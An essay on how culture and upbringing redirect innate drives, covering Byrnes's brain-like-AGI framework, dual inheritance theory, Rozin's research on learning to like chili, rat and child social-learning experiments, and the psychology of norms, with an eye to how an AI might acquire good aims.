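# How culture and upbringing steer what innate drives aim at, in children and in AI

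## Innate drives, their targets and culture as a second influence

Human beings start life with motivations that nobody has to teach them, which psychologists call innate drives. Babies like sweet milk, dislike pain and, within months, want particular people near them. Genes roughly determine what triggers each drive and whether the experience feels good or bad. Most of what adults want is far more specific. Everyone gets hungry, but some adults love a blue cheese that others cannot bear to smell, and people who all dislike disgrace disagree about what is disgraceful. Much of the difference comes from culture, the beliefs, values, skills and rules that people learn from one another. Psychologists, anthropologists and neuroscientists study how far this learning shapes what people want. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) follow their work in the hope that an artificial learner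 could acquire good aims in a comparable way.

### A drive, its strength and its target

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the wish to be admired is innate, and calls the reward behind it Approval Reward. Two teenagers may feel this wish equally strongly but have different targets for it. A target is the particular thing, person, activity or idea that a drive comes to aim at in one person's life. One teenager spends her afternoons among skateboarders and practises the same jump until her shins are raw. The other, whose older cousin reads ancient Greek, stays up at night studying it with a dictionary. The strength of a drive can also vary while its target stays the same. A third teenager, who cares little what others think of him, may also skateboard but practise only in good weather.

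Everyday words blur the difference between how strong a drive is and what it aims at. "Ambitious" can describe a strong wish for admiration or a taste for one sort of career. Saying that a society "makes children competitive" could mean that it strengthens a drive or only that it holds more contests. In both cases, evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the other.

Innate drives should also be distinguished from conscious goals. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt. No gene could supply that goal, because people have to learn what debt is. He thinks such goals come from a complicated interplay between innate drives and learned ideas. He uses "an innate drive related to altruism" to mean some circuitry that helps explain why people sometimes find kind acts attractive, not the dictionary concept of altruism. He doesn't expect circuits to match English words neatly.

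### Reward, learned value and the two subsystems

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, has two useful terms. A reward is a signal of how good or bad what is happening now is. A learned value is an estimate, based on experience, of how much reward a thing or a plan will bring. Suppose the skateboarder expects a new trick to bring a glow worth 2 on some scale, and her friends' cheers produce a glow worth 6. The surprise is 4. If her brain corrects its estimate by half of each surprise, the trick now has a value of 4, and next time she will feel somewhat drawn to it before anyone cheers. The brain seems to do something similar. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel prediction errors like hers. Genes still determine what triggers the reward, but whatever tends to come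 before the reward gains value too.

Byrnes extends this division of labour to the whole brain. *Two subsystems* (2026), a chapter of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, separates a learning subsystem from a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. On his account, it starts with random settings and produces nothing useful until experience has adjusted them. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits in some detail. For instance, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, slowing growth and fertility, and dulling pain.

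The steering subsystem does some things on its own, such as raising goosebumps in the cold, but its more important job here is sending rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why a human cortex learns to do human things and a squirrel's cortex learns to do squirrel things, although both use roughly similar learning procedures. A human brainstem might reward gaining social status, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in autumn. Similarly, one program can master chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

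The Asterisk essay cites, as evidence for Byrnes's theory, a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions in those regions, but it does not show that the cortex begins as randomly as Byrnes supposes. The essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls the theory far from validated in its details. Byrnes himself regards the two-part division as solid and the particular circuits he proposes for social feelings as much more speculative.

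### Why the genes cannot name "honesty"

If this picture is even roughly right, the steering subsystem issues the rewards, but everything a person understands about the world is stored in the learning subsystem, in a form that developed after birth. The steering subsystem has no category for grades, debt, popularity or soy sauce, which are Byrnes's examples, or for honesty. Genes cannot encode the instruction "feel good about honesty", because no group of neurons represents honesty when the genes assemble the brain, and nothing determines in advance which group eventually will.

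Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that the genome cannot wire up a fear of death by linking fear directly to the concept of death. Engineers who train an artificial neural network cannot say beforehand where in it the concept "tree" will form, and Turner infers that the genome likewise cannot determine in advance where "death" will form in the brain. Turner grants that the genome helps shape every adult concept indirectly, much as a programmer shapes a network by choosing the training procedure and the data.

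One could object that the genome does not need to specify where the relevant neurons are. It might encode a few crude examples of a thing and, once the brain has developed, attach the reaction to whichever neurons respond most to them. This objection is fair where crude examples exist, and Byrnes's own solution is similar. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he calls the difficulty a "symbol grounding problem". His simplest example is the fear of spiders. The brainstem contains a rough detector for small skittering shapes, which responds to spiders and some centipedes. When it fires, it triggers a jolt of alarm and draws attention to the spot, so that the person stops daydreaming and thinks about the spider. A learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, learns to associate the jolt with whatever in the person's current thoughts would have predicted it. After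 enough encounters, it has linked the alarm to the look of a spider, the word "spider" and a certain corner of the basement. Hearing that there is a spider behind them is then enough to alarm the person, even though the brainstem has detected nothing.

Honesty has no typical shape, sound or smell for an innate detector to pick up. Any appeal it has must therefore come from something such a detector can register, perhaps a warm voice or an angry face, while the child is thinking about having told the truth. Because other people largely decide when the voice is warm, Byrnes's account implies that upbringing has to supply what the innate equipment leaves out.

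### Culture as a second line of inheritance

Most researchers in cultural evolution use a definition of culture from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the modern field. In *Culture Is Essential*, the opening chapter of their book *Not By Genes Alone* (2005), they define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that people acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social transmission. This information includes values and attitudes as well as facts and skills, whether or not the person is aware of having them.

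The general term for this kind of acquisition is social learning. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defines it as any learning that other people influence, which includes nearly everything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). Even a child alone in a kitchen, finding out for herself what tastes good, is choosing among foods that earlier generations bred, bought and put on the shelf. Henrich therefore uses a narrower term, cultural learning, for cases where the learner seeks information from others.

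Dual inheritance theory, which Richerson and Boyd helped to found, treats genes and culture as two systems of inheritance that influence each other. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, compare them to a symbiosis in one body. People get their genes from two parents at conception, but they learn culture over many years from parents, teachers, friends and strangers. They can also choose what to adopt, so a useful practice may spread through a whole population within a generation. Genes influence culture because evolved brains make some ideas easier to learn or more appealing than others. Culture also influences genes. For example, farming, a cultural invention, filled diets with starch, and natural selection then favoured people with more copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests it.

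This mutual shaping happens in populations over many generations. Within a single childhood the genes do not change, and nearly all the influence runs from culture to a brain whose drives are already in place.

Researchers disagree about whether genes or culture has the stronger influence. The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that genes hold culture on a very long leash (quoted in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*). Richerson likes to reply that there is a pretty big dog on the other end, according to ProSocial World's *A socio cultural anthropologist makes dual inheritance theory come to life*. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, explained that if the constraint is strong enough, a social scientist can predict behaviour while ignoring how people pass ideas on. Rogers found that the models available at the time suggested the constraint was not that strong, but were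 inconclusive. According to Mesoudi (2024) in *Cultural Evolution*, it is still unsettled how far universal features of the mind shape what cultures contain.

### Three things culture might change

The claim that culture is a second influence on what people want is vague unless we specify what culture changes. Culture could change at least three things, and only one of these changes would redirect a drive in the strong sense.

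Culture may change what a person encounters. For example, nobody becomes a skateboarder in a country without skateboards. Richerson and colleagues recount that when sweet potatoes that could tolerate cool weather reached the highlands of New Guinea a few centuries ago, the population exploded and a spurt of social innovation followed. The new crop could have had these effects without changing people's hunger or what they thought worth having.

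Culture may also change what a person believes about the means to an end. Richerson and Boyd describe how people come to take bitter medicine. Bitterness is an innate warning of poison, and willow bark is bitter, but it also contains salicylic acid, which relieves some ailments. Once the belief that it works has spread, a whole population will take it even though it still tastes bad to them. They wanted to get well before they heard of willow bark, and that goal has not changed. They would stop taking the bark if they learned that it did not work.

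Culture may instead change what a person wants for its own sake, which is redirection in the strong sense. Philosophers call such motivation intrinsic and contrast it with instrumental motivation, which is wanting something for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists this contrast among the main points that divide theories of norm psychology, the mental processes by which people learn, obey and enforce social rules.

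A change in what someone wants and a change in their beliefs about how to get it can produce identical behaviour. Byrnes imagines an artificial system that is trying to invent a better solar cell and looks for surprising facts because it has learned that surprises help. An observer would call it curious, though it has no curiosity drive. Studies of children face the same ambiguity. *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes* (Henrich, Blasi and colleagues, 2022) cites laboratory work in which people acquired goals, food tastes, and preferences for fairness and altruism from others. These go beyond factual beliefs, but a child who gives away sweets after watching a generous adult may have come to value giving, or may have worked out what pleases adults.

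The best-known case in this literature is the culture of honour in the American South, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied and Richerson and Boyd later summarised. In the rural and small-town South, murder rates are high for quarrels between acquaintances but not for killings during other crimes. At the University of Michigan, Nisbett and Cohen had an accomplice bump into some students and mutter an insult. Each student in the study then met a very large football player walking straight at him down a narrow hall. Northerners stepped aside at about six feet, whether or not they had been insulted. Southerners stepped aside at nine feet if they had not been insulted and at three feet if they had. In a similar experiment, insulted Southerners had much bigger rises in cortisol and testosterone than insulted Northerners.

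Nisbett and Cohen trace the code to herding country with little law, where a reputation for violence protected a man's livestock. For the herder, then, a quick temper was a means to an end. The student in the corridor had no livestock, and the football player was not the man who had insulted him, so a calculation of advantage doesn't explain his conduct well. Holding his ground seems to have mattered to him in itself. A defender of fixed drives could reply that all the students may have wanted respect equally, and that the Southerners had simply absorbed a different idea of how a man keeps it, so thoroughly that they acted on it without reflection and their hormones responded too. The experiment shows that culture has a deep influence, but it doesn't show whether culture changed what the Southerners wanted or only their idea of how to get it.

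### Independent of the drives, or only through them?

This raises the more general question of whether culture can motivate people on its own or only through the drives they already have.

Byrnes takes the second view. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* he holds that all human desires, including the desires for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. Richerson and Boyd call culture an "ultimate cause" of behaviour, which seems to contradict this. Biologists distinguish the proximate cause of a behaviour, its immediate trigger, from its ultimate cause, the evolutionary reason that the trigger works. The proximate cause of geese flying south is that shorter days alter their hormones, and the ultimate cause is that geese that responded in this way survived. Richerson and Boyd argue that selection acts on ideas too, and they give low fertility as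 an example. Values that bring prestige and economic success in modern societies may also lead people to have fewer children, but these values still spread because others imitate prestigious people.

That is a good argument that culture can work against the genes' reproductive success, but it doesn't show that culture can do without the drives. The ambitious professional with one child may well be acting on an ordinary innate wish for admiration. Speech requires a throat and a mouth, yet anatomy explains very little about which sentence a person says. Similarly, drives could be necessary for any value to take hold but explain very little about which one does. If so, Byrnes is right about the mechanism inside a person, and Richerson and Boyd are right that explaining what that person ends up wanting requires looking at the history of a population.

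Innate drives may help to select the content of culture as well as carry it. Theorists of cultural attraction, a school that began with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, hold that people seldom copy ideas exactly. They rebuild them from fragments, and shared dispositions, some of them innate, pull the rebuilt versions towards the same few forms. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture also partly shapes how people acquire it, because imitation and other tools of social learning are themselves products of cultural evolution.

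A clean test would need a value that someone learned from other people without the help of any innate reward, and that survives when every innate reward is gone. Such a case is hard even to describe. Money and punishment are easy to remove, but a woman who keeps a promise that nobody will ever hear about can still imagine what her grandmother would have thought of her, and that imagined approval may itself be an innate reward.

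## How something learned from others comes to be wanted

Chili pepper is an easier case than a promise kept in private, because we know which innate reaction other people's influence has to overcome. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chili hot, causes a burning pain by activating a channel in the mouth's nerve endings that also responds to heat. Young children dislike chili, even in Mexico. Yet about a third of the world's people eat hot peppers every day because they "love the burn", as the psychologist Paul Rozin put it in a talk described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*.

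### How the burn of chili becomes a pleasure

For *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, Rozin and Schiller (1980) studied 63 people from a Mexican village and 57 students and Hispanic Americans in the United States. They interviewed people, watched Mexican families at meals, and gave tasters increasing doses of capsaicin to measure how much each could detect, enjoy and tolerate. The villagers ate chili about three times a day and the Americans only a few times a week, but most people in both groups liked it.

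People who like chili still feel the irritation, and they enjoy the same burning that puts off everyone else. Rozin calls this switch from disliking a sensation to liking it a hedonic reversal. It goes further than the case of willow bark, which stays unpleasant. Mexican children make the switch by about age six or seven.

In *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, Rozin rejects some obvious explanations for why people come to like chili, including addiction, which he rejects outright. Another is desensitization, in which nerve endings respond less to capsaicin after repeated exposure. The effect is real: *Spicy Personality* (Uçuk and Spence, 2026) reviews several experiments in which regular eaters rated the same dose as less intense than other people did. But a weaker burn explains only why people can bear chili, not why they seek out the burn, and 43% of the people in Rozin's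 figures like it close to the most they can stand. Rozin also finds it insufficient that chili is useful, supplying vitamins and cooling people by making them sweat. That seems right, because someone who ate chili only for the vitamins would treat it like willow bark, as a medicine to take rather than a food to enjoy.

Rozin and Schiller concluded that gradually increasing exposure seems to be enough to produce a liking for chili pepper, but this explains when the liking appears better than why. They thought people might come to like the burn because it accompanies good things, such as more flavor in bland food, the effects of the meal after swallowing, or social rewards. Alternatively, the original dislike might be part of the pleasure. Capsaicin sets off the body's alarm without doing any damage, and an eater who has learned this can enjoy the alarm, as people enjoy roller coasters and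 very hot baths. Rozin and Schiller call such pleasures "constrained risks".

These explanations differ about what has changed. On the association account, the burn itself has become pleasant. On the constrained-risk account, the steering subsystem may still react to the burn as a threat, and the pleasure depends on a learned judgement that there is no danger. On both accounts, other people matter, at least at the start, because the family puts the chili in the food and shows that nobody comes to harm. In an interview for WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), Rozin said that liking chili probably depends on how much others have pressed or taught a person to eat it.

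Uçuk and Spence think such accounts leave out personality. People who seek strong sensations tend to like spicy food more, and in one twin study genetic differences accounted for 18–58% of the variation. These findings help explain why one sister likes hot sauce and the other doesn't, but they explain much less about why nearly everyone in one village likes a burn that nearly everyone somewhere else avoids.

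### Rats, chimpanzees and the need for company

None of the animals in the Mexican village preferred chili, even though they ate it every day in the leftovers, as Rozin observed in a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010). Rozin and two colleagues then tried to create the preference in laboratory rats and largely failed.

At least two chimpanzees have made the same switch as humans. Rozin and Keith Kennel, a chimpanzee specialist, offered spiced crackers to two domesticated chimpanzees at the University of Pennsylvania, and both came to prefer them. The liking therefore does not require language or a cuisine. But the study included only two animals, and both had lived close to people. That contact might explain their preference, or chimpanzees might be better than rats at learning that a warning sensation is harmless.

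Other rats can influence which foods a rat prefers. In *Enduring social enhancement of rats' preferences for the palatable and the piquant*, Galef (1989) gave rats eight half-hour meetings with a "demonstrator" rat that had just eaten one of two roughly equally tasty diets. The observers then preferred the demonstrator's diet for more than a month. Contact with the diet alone did not have this effect. In *Individual differences in responses of Norway rats to social induction*, 36 rats met a demonstrator that had eaten food flavoured with cayenne pepper. Some of the 36 then ate substantial amounts of the peppered food and others did not.

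A rat comes to prefer a food after smelling it on another rat's breath together with carbon disulfide, a chemical that breath contains. Experimenters can produce the same preference without the other rat by pairing the food's smell with the chemical, according to the review *Social learning in humans and other animals*. Carbon disulfide looks like the sort of crude trigger that Byrnes thinks genes can specify. The genes don't need to list any foods, because the rat learns which ones to prefer from what other rats have eaten.

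Rats may eat more of a food without liking it more, so one group of experimenters also looked at the rats' reactions to flavours. In *Interaction With Demonstrator Rats Changes Observer Rats' Affective Responses to Flavors*, they first taught rats to dislike a flavoured drink and then let them meet a rat that had drunk it. When the experimenters later put the drink straight into the rats' mouths, these rats showed fewer signs of distaste than rats that had met one that drank water. Social contact had made the drink less unpleasant to them, at least when the dislike was learned. An innate dislike, such as that of cayenne, is harder to change, and a demonstrator's example has less effect the hotter the food is.

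### Conditioned reinforcement

Eating chili involves exposure, association and company all at once. In *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), Francesco Rigoli, a psychologist at City St George's, University of London, tries to separate the ways something can become worth having, relying on experiments with plainer objects. He calls whatever a person wants for its own sake an end, and assigns a number to its worth. In his example, a chocolate bar has a worth of 10, while the fridge that holds it is only a means and has a worth of 0.

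Rigoli calls the list of such worths the reward function. Byrnes uses the term only for innate rewards and would count most later additions as learned value. They disagree mainly about words, and both want to know how something with a worth of 0 comes to be wanted for its own sake. Rigoli calls the result an acquired incentive.

In conditioned reinforcement, a neutral thing becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a reward. Experimenters show a rat a visual cue and then give the rat food. Later they give it a lever that turns on the cue but delivers no food, and the rat presses the lever repeatedly. This doesn't prove that the rat wants the cue for its own sake, because it may be pressing in the hope of food.

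In an experiment that Rigoli treats as decisive, Parkinson and colleagues trained rats to expect sugar water after a cue, then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick. If the rats had wanted the cue only because it led to sugar water, they should have lost interest in the lever that produced the cue. They kept pressing it, which showed that they had come to value the cue apart from the sugar water.

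A cue can also gain value from another cue that already has it. In an experiment by Rescorla, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but still reacted to the tone, which had never been paired with food. Value may therefore depend less on its original source with each step away from it, although Rescorla measured whether the animals reacted to the tone, not whether they would work for it.

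Other people arrange many of the pairings that humans learn from. If parents bring out a cake whenever their daughter passes an exam, she may start to care about passing. Children can also learn from pairings that happen to someone else. Arenson (1976) had some children watch others who saw a visual cue and then received a reward for a correct action. The watchers later worked to see the cue, even though it brought them no reward. Rigoli points out that nobody has repeated this experiment with a spoiled reward, so the watchers may still have been hoping for the reward.

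Conditioned reinforcement is a weak explanation for lasting values because it fades. Someone who repeatedly meets an acquired incentive without the original reward gradually stops working for it. The loss may not be permanent, since in classical conditioning a reaction that has disappeared in one place can return in another, but nobody has properly tested whether acquired incentives also return. Rigoli also notes that people tend to keep the ethical values they form when young, which suggests that such values resist fading or that something keeps renewing them.

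### Wanting what others want

A child may also come to want something because others want it, even if the child sees no reward for it. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning. In the best-known related experiment, Albert Bandura and colleagues let children watch an adult attack a doll. Nobody rewarded the adult, yet the children later attacked the doll themselves, when the adult was no longer there to please. They may have copied the movements automatically. Rigoli thinks it is also possible that they believed the adult wanted to damage the doll and came to want this themselves.

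An experiment with plastic discs gives clearer evidence. Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) asked children aged three to five to do a task and gave them a small disc for each correct answer. The discs made no difference to how well they did. The children then watched other children receive discs for doing a task, but couldn't see what the others did to get them. Afterwards the experimenters gave the watchers another task, again with discs for correct answers, and this time the discs improved their performance.

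Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself. The children had never exchanged a disc for anything, and while watching they had done nothing that anyone could have rewarded. This is the best evidence he finds for imitative incentive learning, and it is good evidence that watching others can be enough to make an object motivating, but it is less clear why. A four-year-old who sees discs going to other children may suspect that discs are good for something, or may want not to be left out, and in either case the disc would be a means to something else. The experimenters could not spoil the reward behind the disc, as Parkinson and colleagues did with sugar water, because no such reward was known.

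Other evidence that people pick up wants from each other is weaker. In a study by Aarts and colleagues, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it, so the story reminded them of a want they had rather than giving them a new one.

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, apply both kinds of learning to a whole society, using French serfs of the High Middle Ages as an example. A lord who held the local court could punish a serf who defied him, so experience taught the serf to value obedience, and seeing a neighbour punished could teach the same lesson. The serf's children also grew up among adults who treated obedience as good. If the lord then lost his court, defiance would no longer bring punishment, and conditioned reinforcement would begin to favour other values. But children would still see their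 elders obeying and might adopt the old value from them. Rigoli and Lennon therefore expect direct experience to adapt values to new conditions and imitation to slow that change. The serf's values are hypothetical, so the example illustrates the theory but does not test it.

### What a single demonstration changes

The disc experiment doesn't show what happens in the learner at the moment of watching. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) studied this question quantitatively in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. Their participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, each of which won or lost a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time and the worse one 30% in one experiment, and 60% and 40% in another. Between their own choices, participants saw which symbol another player picked but not whether it won. They believed this player was the person who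 had arrived with them, but a computer made the choices. It picked the better symbol 80% of the time when simulating a skilled player and 20% of the time when simulating an unskilled one.

Najar and colleagues compared three accounts of imitation, along with a baseline in which people learn only from their own wins and losses. According to decision biasing, seeing a choice tilts the learner's next decision and leaves her estimate of the symbol's value alone. According to model-based imitation, she works out what the other player values, keeps that as a separate record, and consults it when she chooses. According to value shaping, the other player's choice acts like a small reward and directly raises the value that she herself gives to the symbol:

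Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ × [1 − Q(d)]

Here *d* is the symbol the other player chose, Q(d) is its value to the learner, and αᵢ is the imitation rate, which sets how much a demonstration counts. The 1 is the pseudo-reward, as if the learner had just won a point. If the symbol has a value of 0.2 and the imitation rate is 0.3, the new value is 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44. A second demonstration raises it to about 0.61, a smaller step because the value is already closer to 1. In the version that fitted best, the symbol the other player did not choose loses value at the same time.

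Value shaping differs from decision biasing in its later effects. Suppose that after one demonstration the learner tries the symbol herself and loses a point, and that she moves her estimate halfway to each outcome. Under value shaping, the symbol's value falls from 0.44 to −0.28. Under decision biasing, the value was still 0.2 after the demonstration, and it falls to −0.4. The gap between the two values shrinks from 0.24 to 0.12, so her own bad experience has reduced the demonstration's effect but not removed it.

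To compare the four accounts, Najar and colleagues estimated the share of participants that each one described best, and the probability that the leading account really had the largest share. By chance, each account would have a share of 0.25.

| Data | Best-fitting account | Estimated share of participants | Probability that it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people), skilled player | Value shaping | 0.90 | 1.00 |
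| Experiment 1, unskilled player | Own outcomes only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2 (44 people), skilled player | Value shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2, unskilled player | Own outcomes only | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Experiment 3 (302 people), both players | Value shaping | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Value shaping explained people's choices clearly better than the alternatives when the other player was worth copying. Its advantage was smaller in the third experiment, which used data from an earlier study with real players and shifting odds. Decision biasing wrongly predicted that a demonstration's influence would drop between the learner's next choice and the one after. Model-based imitation could reproduce the lasting influence, though not quite as closely as value shaping did. People gave more weight to their own wins and losses than to what they saw the other player do.

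Participants never saw the other player's results, so they had to judge that player's skill some other way. Najar and colleagues propose that a learner trusts a player who keeps choosing what the learner already thinks is best. A model with this rule fitted the first two experiments better than one with a fixed imitation rate. The rule also implies that demonstrations most influence people who already partly agree with them.

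Najar and colleagues show that social information can enter the same running estimate of a symbol's value as a person's own rewards and stay there, as it would have to if values spread by imitation. But the word "value" can mislead here. Rigoli rightly objects that the symbols always stood for winnings, so a participant who saw someone choose a symbol may only have concluded that it was more likely to win. In that case, her belief about how to win points changed, but she still wanted points. The task therefore could not show anyone coming to want a symbol for its own sake.

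### Social influence in the brain

Brain scans offer another way to tell whether a person's evaluation has changed or only her answer. In *Social influence modulates the neural computation of value* (2011), Jamil Zaki, Jessica Schirmer and Jason Mitchell had people rate the attractiveness of faces and then showed them ratings that supposedly came from their peers. When the participants rated the faces again inside a brain scanner, their ratings had moved towards those of their peers. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that respond to how much a person values something, had shifted in the same direction. If the participants had only changed their answers, there would be no obvious reason for this activity to change.

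An experiment by Lebreton and colleagues, which Najar and colleagues cite in support of value shaping, suggests one way this could happen. As people watched others act, signals from brain regions that respond to other people's actions gradually affected reward signals in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the ventral prefrontal cortex.

Neither scan can show whether people have come to want something for itself or as a means to something else. Burke and colleagues damaged the orbitofrontal cortex of rats and found that the rats could no longer treat a cue as a sign of a particular food, though they could still seek the cue for its own sake. If human brains work similarly, activity in that region may reflect what people expect a face to lead to, such as agreement with their friends, as much as any pleasure in the face itself. Activity in the nucleus accumbens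 is also ambiguous, because dopamine signals there may contribute to both kinds of learning. The scans are good evidence that social influence affects more than what people say, but weak evidence about what people ultimately want.

### A changed want or mere compliance

A person complies when she does what others expect while her own preference stays the same. The simplest test is to see what she does when they are absent. A boy who eats chili only in front of his uncles is complying, while one who also adds it to his eggs when he is alone probably likes it. Checking again weeks later also helps, since a preference that lasts that long is unlikely to be a reaction to somebody's presence.

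These checks do not catch every case, because a person may still have the expected reward in mind. Garvert and colleagues had participants choose between small sums soon and larger sums later, then make the same choices on behalf of someone else, who showed after each choice which option he would have preferred. When participants chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards his. Nobody was asking them to please him any more, so they were not simply complying. But his approval may have rewarded the choices that suited him, so Rigoli does not count the study as imitative incentive learning.

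Parkinson and colleagues used a stricter test on rats: they spoiled the original reward and checked whether the behaviour survived. For a child who has learned to work hard because her teacher praises her, the equivalent test would be to make his praise worthless to her, perhaps by letting her find out that he praises everyone, and see whether she still works hard. Rigoli knows of no such evidence for goals that people pursue because somebody told them to, so they may still be seeking approval.

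Compliance can still be how a want begins. The boy who eats chili to impress his uncles gets the gradual exposure that Rozin and Schiller thought was enough to create a liking for it. After enough meals he may want chili for its own sake, and he may not be able to say when that changed.

A child can see or taste chili, discs and symbols, but not generosity or respect for tradition. No experiment has shown how either value could become an acquired incentive. Rigoli suggests that the brain generalizes, though he calls the idea speculative. A girl praised for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents may come to value each of these, then identify "respecting tradition" as what they have in common, and pursue it in situations where nobody has ever praised her.

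## Norm psychology: learning rules and caring about them

Much of what people call respecting tradition is following rules, such as covering your head in certain places, letting your grandmother speak first, or never stepping over someone's food. Some philosophers and anthropologists think children come to care about such rules more directly than Rigoli suggests. In their view, noticing that the people around her expect something is enough to make a child want to do it and resent those who don't.

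### What makes a rule a norm

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012), a chapter first published in 2006, gave the field its name. It defines a norm as a rule about which actions are required, permissible or forbidden, whether or not any law or institution backs it.

A man who always takes the same seat on the bus has a habit. If he sits elsewhere one morning, he may feel odd, but nobody is angry with him. If he likes window seats, that is a preference, and he doesn't think less of people who like the aisle. But if he stays seated while a woman on crutches stands beside him, he has broken a norm, and other passengers glare at him even where no law requires him to get up. Laws and norms often coincide, as with theft, but some laws have no norm behind them. Plenty of people cross an empty road against the light, for example, and nobody minds.

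Every known society has norms, which share a few themes but vary widely in content. Nearly all restrict violence, for example. The Semai of the Malaysian rain forest forbid insults as well as blows, while the Yanomamö of South America allow men to settle quarrels by fighting and admire those who do it boldly. Even the ban on incest has exceptions, since brothers and sisters married openly in Roman Egypt. Sripada and Stich therefore doubt that any particular norm is innate. They think people inherit the means of acquiring norms.

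### From noticing a rule to resenting its breach

Suppose a six-year-old girl spends the summer with grandparents she hardly knows, and at dinner nobody eats until her grandfather has picked up his spoon. On Sripada and Stich's model, an innate acquisition mechanism first has to register this as a rule and not a coincidence. They don't know what cues it uses. Punishment can't be the only one, because children learn some rules without seeing anyone break them. The psychologist James Blair proposed that children learn that an act is wrong from their caretakers' sad faces, but Sripada and Stich accept the philosopher Shaun Nichols's argument that sad faces are neither necessary nor sufficient. Being told the rule seems to help. Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of children's misdeeds in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, and found that children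 in both places heard the same explicit instructions again and again.

The mechanism then infers the rule. What happens at a few dinners fits "wait for grandfather", but it also fits "wait for the oldest person" and "wait for whoever sits by the window".

The inferred rule goes into what Sripada and Stich call a norm database. The girl might store it as a sentence, or she might store remembered examples and judge new cases by their similarity to them. Storing examples would explain why moral teachers rely so much on parables, and why a person may judge the same act differently on different days, when different examples come to mind. Westra and Andrews, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that some norms are not represented in anyone's mind and emerge from repeated interactions.

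Once the rule is in the database, a second innate mechanism makes the girl want to follow it. It also detects when someone breaks the rule and makes her want to punish them. When her little brother grabs his spoon first, she is cross with him, although nobody has taught her to be. Sripada and Stich think the motive to punish works through emotions, chiefly anger. In one experiment they cite, low doses of sulpiride, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, reduced people's anger and their willingness to punish unfairness. Sripada and Stich found no persuasive evidence that emotions also motivate people to follow rules.

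All of this happens automatically, and the girl cannot choose to stop it. Sripada and Stich suspect that people also keep a separate store of moral opinions, which they can revise by reasoning. They call this the "two sets of books" hypothesis and admit that they have little evidence for it. If they are right, the girl may decide years later that table manners are nonsense and still flinch when a guest starts eating early.

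On this model the motive is innate and very general, and culture supplies its target. Genes would not have to specify honesty if they could specify something like "do what people here require". But the difficulty that Turner and Byrnes raise applies here too. A rule that a child has inferred is a learned concept, and a diagram of boxes and arrows doesn't explain how an innate motive would become linked to that concept in her brain. Byrnes's candidate for the link is Approval Reward, since a child can receive other people's approval while thinking of any rule.

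### Complying when nobody is looking

Sripada and Stich's boldest claim is that people have an intrinsic motive to comply with norms, and not only a wish for a reward, a favour or a good reputation. They argue that this motive adds to self-interest, so people comply more than self-interest alone would predict. Their claim allows that people sometimes break norms, and that self-interest can play a part when they comply. One of their examples is someone who leaves a tip at a highway restaurant that she will never visit again.

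Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* distinguishes internalized norms from incentivized ones, where a person's motive responds more to an outside incentive than to the rule. Telling them apart would require removing the incentive, as Parkinson and colleagues did with their rats.

Fehr and Gächter came close to doing this in an experiment with 240 people, which Sripada and Stich describe. Players in groups of four each received 20 units of money, which they could keep or invest in a common project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four players. If everyone invested everything, each player ended with 32 units, but a player who kept all 20 while the other three invested everything ended with 44. In one version, players could then pay 1 unit to take 3 units from someone else. The groups changed after every round and everyone was anonymous, so punishers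 could not expect to benefit if anyone behaved better later. Over six rounds, 84.3% of the players still punished somebody at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

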